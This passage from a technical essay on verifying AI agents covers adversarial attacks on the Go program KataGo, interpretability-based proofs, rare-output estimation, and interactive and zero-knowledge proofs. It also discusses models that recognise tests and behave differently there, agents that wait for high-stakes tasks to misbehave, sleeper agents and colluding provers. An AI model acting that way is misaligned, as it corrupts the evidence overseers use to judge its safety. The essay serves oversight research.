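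A search for failures that finds none doesn't support a bound of 3/n on the failure rate, because it doesn't sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in the world. Its value as evidence depends on how well it finds failures that exist, which testers can measure only on policies with known failures.

### The Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It was given the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

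The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs beat the adversary, which defeats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

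One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been widely used for three years by then, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

Repairs have worked against known attacks and failed against new ones. An earlier adversary beat KataGo, when KataGo played without searching ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too soon. A simple rule about when to pass stopped that attack, and the researchers then trained the adversary that uses rings. In December 2022, the KataGo team began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The ring adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won again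 with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and their own defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

| Defended version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
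|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with further attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same version, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same version and the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

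The first row comes from Wang and colleagues. The 27% is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, and the 4% is from the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. The 4% result shows that searching further ahead can defeat a particular attack, though other adversaries won often even against deep search. Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the version it beat. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play, where a program only meets opponents that play as it does.

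A clean record against strong opponents limits how often KataGo loses to similar opponents. It puts no limit on losses to an opponent who seeks out positions that KataGo handles badly, and such positions were not hard to find despite its high average performance. Average performance may be what matters for an agent whose main hazards are weather or worn parts, because those hazards don't change in response to its weaknesses. But an agent that deals with the public will meet people who look for weaknesses to exploit. Its overseer can measure how much effort a new attacker needs to make it fail, but the result is informative only if the attacker can adapt to the latest repair.

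### Tests that the agent recognises

Tests can mislead if a capable agent recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. Its failure rate in tests is 0.5%, a tenth of the real one. If it recognises every test, it passes them all, and further tests of the same kind add no information about its behaviour in use.

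Many models can distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed planned in advance. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

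Li and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it. The evidence on that is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. The experiments are stronger evidence, because models that remarked on being tested might have refused the same requests anyway.

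*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models in its experiments very rarely mentioned being tested, though they may have noticed without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But it also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

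A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse in it, because, as Li and colleagues point out, it has worked out that its actions have no consequences there. Whether the model behaves better or worse, its failure rate in tests no longer estimates its failure rate in use. Researchers can try to make tests more realistic, or alter the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of them. Altering the activity requires access to the weights, and the overseer also has to know that the change removed the recognition without affecting anything else that matters.

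### When testing is the main evidence

Defenders of testing reply that it is the only kind of evidence available for the largest models. Proofs about how such models behave over whole tasks are infeasible, whereas testing works on a network of any size. According to Li and colleagues, evaluations are already the main evidence in AI companies' safety cases for their models.

The reply is largely right about what is available today, although researchers are also working on estimates that use the network's weights instead of samples of its behaviour. Running enough tests is often easier than it seems. Ten thousand copies of a software agent could finish three million one-hour tasks in under two weeks. It is much harder to find three million situations that resemble real use and to judge every outcome correctly. A judge that misses half of all failures, whatever their kind, doubles the bound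 on the failure rate. If it always misses one kind, such as well-hidden sabotage, the tests give no bound on that kind.

Even when no alternative is available, whether a bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on the harm and on how often people use the agent. A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable if the agent's failures are refunds to the wrong customer. At a billion uses a day, even a rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's method of simulating real conversations to estimate how often its models misbehave also becomes less precise when the behaviour is rare enough.

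An overseer can avoid the gap between tests and use by monitoring the agent's real work, starting with tasks where people can undo a mistake. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching then has a reason to behave well throughout. But the record covers only the tasks the agent has had so far, and an agent could wait for a more important one to misbehave. Monitoring also detects an irreversible failure only after it has happened, when it is too late.

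## Estimates and proofs drawn from the network's internals

The weights of a network determine how often it fails on a given distribution of inputs. An overseer who has the weights can therefore try to work out the failure rate from how the network computes its answers, instead of waiting for a failure to turn up in a test. Even partial knowledge of the computation can shorten a proof that the failure rate is below some limit, and can make it possible to estimate the rate of failures too rare to find by testing.

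### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to describe what a network's weights compute as an algorithm that people can follow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to shorten proofs about accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run a network on every one. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs.

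Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations per network and soon becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. Each shorter proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on the accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

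The networks' attention gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so 57 gets about 12 times the weight of 55. The networks then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights, and the largest number usually dominates.

Because attention averages what it copies from each position, a network that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the input 12, 30, 57, 41, the program checks inputs such as 12, 12, 57, 41 and 30, 30, 57, 41, which have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other distinct number. Even shorter proofs group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table shows four of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried.

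| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding limits | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the values that someone who accepted the explanation would still have to look up to know what the network does on every input. With no explanation, they would have to look up 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

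Shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding of the network and to guarantee lower accuracy. Checking only inputs with up to three different numbers took four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered it by 25 points. How closely the explanation matched the network also mattered. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly true. In one class of these, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy for networks where this was closer to true, though this accounted for only about 40% of the variation between networks.

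A mistaken explanation can't lead to a false proof, because the mathematical argument holds for any weights. It only lowers the percentage that can be proved. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations of a network, since better ones give tighter limits and shorter proofs. For a safety property, the program would count safe outputs instead of right answers, and a result of 95.3% would mean that at most 4.7% of inputs produce unsafe outputs. The true error rate of these networks is 0.08%, so nearly all of the 4.7 points come from looseness in the proof.

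### Errors that build up

A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix behind the attention weights, each error was small. But the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

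*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate such proofs automatically for larger networks. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers of the first as a combination of features. The error after each layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, plus any new error. If every layer could triple a difference, an error of 0.001 could grow to 59 after ten layers. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the resulting limit on the error is informative for single layers but useless for the whole model.

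Proofs about larger language models cover narrow behaviour. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) altered a model about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, to make it easier to analyse. It then used a solver to prove facts about the small part of the model that closes quotations, for 1,280 fixed prompts. Running the model would also show how it behaves on those prompts, so the more useful result is that its answers stay the same under any small disturbance of the activity in the last layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves facts about attention for every input in a small region around a given one, for example that attention keeps favouring the same parts of the input.

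### Assuming the typical case

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might treat errors with no visible pattern as random noise instead of assuming the worst case. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of up to 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, the errors add up to 1. If they are independent and each has a mean of zero, the total is typically 0.1 or less. An estimate that relies on an assumption like this is a *heuristic estimate*. It can be much tighter than a proven limit, but it is not a proof, and it is wrong if the errors mostly go in the same direction.

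The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is trying to build a verification method on such estimates. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts with an alarm, a program that reads the agent's output and goes off if that output would be catastrophic. If the alarm is also a neural network, it and the agent together form one larger network. The task is then to estimate how often this network outputs "alarm" on a given distribution of inputs.

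Suppose the alarm goes off when some quantity inside it exceeds 5, and the overseer can tell from the weights that this quantity has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula for that distribution gives the probability of an alarm as about 2.9 in 10 million. A million samples would contain no alarm about 75% of the time, and estimating the probability to within about 10% by sampling would take about 350 million samples.

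The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example with a larger gap. An alarm goes off only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10^−18. Measuring the three separately takes a few million samples, but seeing them all together would take about 10^18. If a single cause produces all three conditions, however, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

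### Following a distribution through the layers

Usually nobody knows the distribution of the final quantity in advance. *Cumulant propagation* approximates it layer by layer, starting from the distribution of the inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances, which measure spread, and covariances, which measure how two quantities vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from the bell curve, such as asymmetry.

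The network from the earlier verification example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose x has a standard normal distribution.

1. The two units receive x and −x. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is −1.
2. The formulas for a ReLU unit give each output a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and a variance of about 0.3408. The covariance of the two outputs is about −0.1592, because they are never positive at the same time.
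3. The final output is the sum of the two. Its mean is about 0.798, and its variance is 0.3408 + 0.3408 − 2 × 0.1592, or about 0.363.

Apart from rounding, these are the true mean and variance, and the calculation didn't run the network on any input. A program that ignored the covariance would get a variance of 0.682, nearly twice the true value.

The mean and variance are not enough to estimate the probability of rare events. If the alarm goes off when f(x) exceeds 5, that happens whenever x is above 5 or below −5, which has a probability of about 5.7 in 10 million. A bell curve with mean 0.798 and variance 0.363 gives about 1.6 in a trillion, more than 300,000 times too low, because the true distribution leans to one side and has a much longer tail. To capture this, the method has to track higher-order cumulants.

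Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs. Their program tracks the cumulants of the network's activations, which are statistics such as the mean and variance. It updates them exactly when it multiplies by a layer's weights. At the units, it replaces the ReLU function with polynomials and drops the terms that matter least. If the program tracks cumulants up to order K and each layer has n units, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

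They proved, for networks whose units compute polynomials, that the method can reach a given high accuracy about n times faster than sampling if the number of layers is fixed and n is large enough. In experiments on networks with 256 ReLU units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the program often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it.

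The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last units of their four-layer networks so that each one signals when its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often this happens. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples need, the method estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With that much computation, sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero. The method outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million.

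### The matching sampling principle

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believe that this kind of success is possible for every kind of network, and call this belief the *matching sampling principle*. According to this principle, some estimation program does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time if it also receives an explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. The researchers expect that people often won't be able to understand it, but only the program has to read it. The principle therefore suits an overseer who can't state the agent's policy.

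The program must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but the program must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, the explanation suggests that its average output is 0, and a program finds an output of 1 on all 100 inputs it tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic program keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, so it gives an average of 100/2^20, about 0.0001. The rule also applies inside the network, so the program may not conclude from 100 samples that two units usually switch on together. But it may choose at random which parts to examine.

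In this example the rule gives a worse answer than common sense, because after 100 ones in a row almost anyone would expect another. The rule is meant for networks whose observed behaviour might be misleading, such as an agent that recognises tests. ARC replies that if a network always outputs 1, there must be a short explanation why, and that the program will give the right answer once it has that explanation.

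This reply relies on a conjecture that striking behaviour always has a structural reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of wide random networks as a test case for a formal version of this conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, someone has to find the explanation for the behaviour. ARC proposes to build the explanation during training, with a second program that tracks the weights as they change and uses about as much computation as training.

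### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how likely language models with one, two and four layers are to produce rare outputs. The inputs were random strings, such as random English words or Python code fragments, and each method estimated how often a particular word would be the model's top choice for the next word. For each of eight kinds of input, the researchers picked 256 words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model.

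Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that trigger the output. Another split the model's final internal activity on ordinary inputs into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent, so any first part could be paired with any second part, and 65,000 samples gave more than four billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates.

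Importance sampling fails when nobody can find a trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function with 2^256 possible outputs. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible. But if the outputs behave as if they were random, each has probability 1/2^256.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers score them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu also found that the method that pairs up parts of the activity overestimates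 the rarest outputs. Their own method searches the model's internal activity in stages, much as RareTrap searches prompts. Its estimates were less biased, but the errors varied more from one output to another.

An overseer whose main worry is underestimating a danger may therefore prefer the method that overestimates. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified limits, partly because the search can settle on internal activity that no real text would produce.

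Neither study covered networks with more than four layers or outputs longer than a single word. The Alignment Research Center notes that developers could block a single dangerous word with a filter, but its researchers worry about behaviour involving long sequences of words or actions.

### Gaps in the programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has its strongest results for networks with random weights, but useful agents have trained weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and ARC's current method drops them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and calls continued failure to find good examples "a huge red flag". In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the last layer of weights trained, but had not solved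 that case.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the center's methods "break down as the depth grows" even for random networks, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. Several contestants reported that sampling still did better on the 32-layer networks of the first phase.

Real inputs don't follow a formula either. An overseer can't learn from the weights how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so the overseer has to measure it. The Alignment Research Center accepts sampling for this purpose because training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, while nothing has shaped the world that way. Its researchers have spent little time on the problem so far.

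Someone could also deliberately scramble a network's weights so that they reveal nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. ARC again proposes watching the training, but that doesn't help an overseer who receives a finished network from someone else.

The method also needs an alarm that recognises catastrophes, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it doesn't know how to build a good enough one. ARC eventually aims to train an agent until its estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably low. But training against an estimate can produce an agent that exploits the estimate's errors without becoming safer, so the estimate would have to stay accurate during that training.

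### Good results for the wrong reasons

ARC also hopes to catch individual outputs that look good but come about in an unusual way. In one of its examples, an AI system guards a diamond, and sensors report whether it is still there. A good report normally comes from the diamond being there, but it could also come from a thief tampering with the sensors. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would compare the reason for a good result on a new input with the reason for good results in training, and raise an alarm if they differ.

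This idea has only slight experimental support. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early signs that interactions between a model's features could help detect sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when they see a hidden trigger. The theory behind the idea is also less developed than the theory behind the estimation work. According to the Alignment Research Center, nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the center's researchers have mostly set it aside while they study why networks perform well.

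## Proofs supplied by a stronger party that is not trusted

The methods so far require the overseer to analyse the weights or run a large number of tests herself. An overseer who lacks the weights, or the computing power to analyse them, can ask a party that has both for a proof. She doesn't have to trust that party if the protocol makes a false claim almost impossible to defend.

### Telling two graphs apart

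An *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. The verifier asks questions, usually random ones, and then accepts or rejects. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition, which allows two kinds of error:

- The *completeness error* is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim from a prover who follows the protocol.
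- The *soundness error* is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in the 1980s using graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles are different, although both have six lines and two lines meet at every point. A person can see this at once. Now suppose the prover claims that two graphs with thousands of points are different, and the verifier has no practical way to compare them.

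1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim. If it is right, she tosses the coin again and repeats the test.

If the graphs are different, a prover who can compare them always answers correctly, so the completeness error is zero. If they are the same, a renamed copy of one looks exactly like a renamed copy of the other, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess the coin flip and is right half the time. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million.

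The verifier learns only that the claim is true, not how the prover tells the graphs apart, because she already knew the correct answer to every question she asked. A proof that reveals only that the claim is true is called a *zero-knowledge proof*. This protocol is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows the rules, since a dishonest verifier could send a third graph and use the prover's answer to identify it.

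In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Deciding who wins a Hex position is such a problem, so a powerful enough prover could convince a modest computer that the first player can win from some position, without giving it a strategy. Shamir's theorem also covers the claim that no input in a region gives a forbidden output and, if the environment model is a short program with finitely many states, the claim that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. An ordinary proof of such a claim may be too long to read, but the exchange with the prover stays short. However, the prover may have to do an exponential amount of work, so practical protocols deal with claims that a prover can establish with a feasible amount of computation.

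### Three claims about an agent

Suppose a company supplies the agent on the line and keeps its network secret. It could offer to prove that an answer is right, for example that a step to the left from the agent's current position keeps it within the interval. It could offer to prove that a particular network, not a cheaper substitute, chose that step. Or it could offer to prove that the network's policy is safe in every situation, so that the agent never leaves the interval.

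None of these claims implies another. A dangerous policy can take many safe steps, and a company can prove that it ran a particular network even if that network is dangerous. A proof that one network is safe does not show that the agent is safe if a different network controls it.

### Answers that come with a proof

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answers to a fixed checking program. Each proof was a pair of integers. For 84 and 30, the model could answer 6 and give the proof −1 and 3. The program checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so none is larger than 6. No wrong answer has such a proof, so the soundness error is zero.

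A model trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time but proved nothing. After training on answers with proofs, the model proved 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%, and training on the intermediate steps of the calculation gave 96%. This last model was right 98.6% of the time, so 2.6% of its answers were right but had no valid proof.

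An accepted proof shows that this particular answer is correct, regardless of which model produced it or how it was trained. If the proof is rejected, the question remains open. The 96% figure is an average over one kind of input, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. For an agent, the answer would be an action, and the checking program would need an exact test of whether that action is safe. The barrier function is such a test for the agent with momentum, but nobody has one for most of what a software agent does.

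### Proof that a particular model ran

A customer who sends a question to a company's server can't tell which model answered it. To prove that it hasn't swapped in a different model, the company can first publish a *commitment*, a short string computed from the model's weights. In practice, nobody can find other weights that give the same string. The company then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

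Checking such a proof can take much less work than running the model. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C. The customer can test this with Freivalds' check. She picks a random list r of zeros and ones, computes B × r, multiplies the result by A, and compares the answer with C × r. If the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2. For matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, one such test takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. Newer systems use more elaborate random tests that the verifier can run with only the commitment, not the matrices.

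*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a system for language models with public weights. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about six cents for a request of this length.

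Sable avoids the rounding errors that cause problems in other proofs by turning the model into a function on whole numbers, which the server has to run instead of the original. This changes the model's behaviour. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the two versions had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and its designers checked the protocol's security proofs with the proof checker Lean. FlashProve works for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, and processes about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor. But by default, each proof takes in 1,024 tokens of text and checks only the next token.

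Researchers are applying similar methods to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a zero-knowledge proof of training for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. In a 512-token test, proving took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

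### Claims about average performance

A company can run a training program exactly as promised and still deliver a bad model, for instance because its data were skewed. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues therefore proposed *PAC (probably approximately correct) verification* in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). In this scheme, the company proves to a customer with little data that its model is close to the best in some class of models.

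The customer can estimate the model's error rate from a modest sample. But an error rate of 15% may be excellent or poor, depending on what the best model in the class achieves. The company therefore has to prove that no model in the class does much better.

Suppose every model in the class answers "no" for numbers below some threshold and "yes" for numbers above it. The company points out that 10% of the data are numbers below 0.4 whose correct answer is "yes", and another 10% are numbers above 0.6 whose correct answer is "no". A model that gets any of the first group right must have a threshold below 0.4, so it gets all of the second group wrong. Every model in the class therefore has an error rate of at least 10%. To check this, the customer only has to confirm the two percentages from a small sample.

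Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models with d thresholds. The company supplies d such pairs of groups, and the customer checks them all together with about √d examples, whereas learning a model takes about d. For d = 10,000, checking takes on the order of 100 examples, compared with 10,000 for learning, but it guarantees only that the model's error is at most about twice the best possible. For another class of models, they proved that checking takes nearly as many examples as learning.

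The company may also have better access to data than the customer. In one protocol, the company can find out the correct answer to any question, while the customer sees only random examples. The customer asks the questions she needs answered and mixes in others whose answers she already knows. Since the company can't tell which questions those are, it risks being caught whenever it gives a false answer.

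In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) showed that for functions that depend on only k of their inputs, the customer needs on the order of 2^k examples, however many inputs there are. They also proved that a handful of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no functions if the company has unlimited computing power, so the useful results are those that require only a feasible amount of computation from the company. These theorems all concern simple classes of functions, and nobody has yet extended them to large neural networks.

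Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an owner who makes a claim to an auditor about a model's average behaviour. Suppose the owner claims that 2% of the model's answers are harmful, and the true rate is 3%. In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws 10,000 inputs, and the owner reports which answers are harmful. About 300 are, so the owner has to misreport about 100 to support the claim. The auditor then examines 300 answers chosen at random. The chance that she misses every false report is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Without the owner's reports, she would have to examine thousands of answers.

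To detect a gap of size g between the claim and the truth, the auditor generally examines on the order of 1/g answers and the owner about 1/g². Couteau and colleagues' own protocol needs the same numbers of evaluations but shorter messages. They proved that no protocol can improve on either number of evaluations, and that an auditor who relies on fresh real-world inputs still has to collect about 1/g² of them.

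People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues show how to allow for this if the gap between the failure rates being compared is more than twice the average disagreement. If the owner's and the auditor's judges give opposite verdicts on 1% of answers, the protocol can't reliably tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 3%. Like a clean test record, the protocol's result puts a limit only on the average failure rate, and that limit holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the audit.

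A second prover can reduce the overseer's work much further. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, study an overseer who has to choose the better of two models with the help of two provers, at least one of them honest. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer takes a laboratory experiment. The overseer takes a random sample of the inputs on which the models disagree and asks both provers for the true answers. If the provers agree, the answers are right, because one prover is honest. If they disagree, she runs the experiment for one input they disagree on and uses the remaining answers of the prover who was right.

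The overseer ends up with a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, where ε can be as small as she likes. With a single prover, she would need the true answers for almost every possible input. The provers have to help her find the inputs on which the models disagree, which may be only a tiny share of all inputs. Canetti and colleagues proved that this takes exponential time in general. Their results are theoretical, and the method shows which of two models is better but not whether either is safe.

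Two copies of the same AI system may both be dishonest, which would break this protocol. Multi-prover interactive proofs don't need an honest prover. The provers may agree on a story in advance, but they can't talk to each other once the questions start, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) reports that the inventors of these proofs compared the provers to suspects covering up a crime.

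### Certifying a network with hidden weights

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a network has a property for every input in a region. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that does this with CROWN, a method that bounds a network's outputs with linear functions.

1. The owner runs CROWN on the network and keeps every intermediate result.
2. The owner publishes commitments to the weights and to all of these results.
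3. The owner proves that each result follows correctly from the earlier ones, and that the final bounds imply the claim.

The proof is shorter than the original calculation because it only has to show that the results are valid, not how the owner found them. CROWN may try many lines before choosing one that stays above a unit's output. For a ReLU unit, the proof only has to check the chosen line at the two ends of the input range. ReLU never curves downwards, so a line that is at or above it at both ends is also at or above it in between. For units with a smooth S-shaped function, checking at most four points is enough.

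The table shows Zhong and colleagues' average times for five of their networks on a single processor core. In each test, the claim was that small changes to one particular input don't alter the network's top-ranked output.

| Network | Units | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of medical questions | ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Controller for a lunar lander | ReLU | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
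| Image classifier, 3 layers | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Image classifier, 4 layers, 2.9 million parameters | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same design | Tanh (S-shaped) | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

In these tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had already proved. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only networks of about 100 parameters. But Sable, which proves that the right model ran, does so for a language model about 10,000 times larger than the largest network in these tests.

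PANDA can also prove more general claims, such as that a weighted sum of the outputs stays below a limit for every input in a box. The conditions on the agent on the line limit the size of its steps everywhere and their direction near the two ends, so they are claims of this kind. If the company proved them, the overseer would know that the agent never leaves the interval in any situation the environment model allows. The overseer would not need to see the agent's weights or actions, because the rest of the argument is public.

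Such a proof covers only the committed network, so the company must also show that this is the network that runs. A proof like those Sable produces, tied to the same commitment, would show this for each action.

PANDA itself has three weaknesses. It rounds the network's numbers, and Zhong and colleagues checked only by experiment that this doesn't undermine the guarantee. With 14-bit numbers, the results differed from CROWN's by less than 0.3% for the ReLU networks but by 6.3% for the tanh network. They point to Azkaban, a slower system that provably accounts for the rounding. The version of PANDA that they timed left out the zero-knowledge parts, which they expect to increase the proving time by a small constant factor. PANDA's proofs also reveal the number and size of the layers unless the owner pads the network with dummy ones.

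Computing time is a larger obstacle for realistic agents. If each of the 2.7 billion boxes in the final check of the lidar drone needed its own 37-second proof, one processor core would take more than 3,000 years. Batching might greatly reduce this time, but the proofs would also have to cover the drone's equations of motion.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

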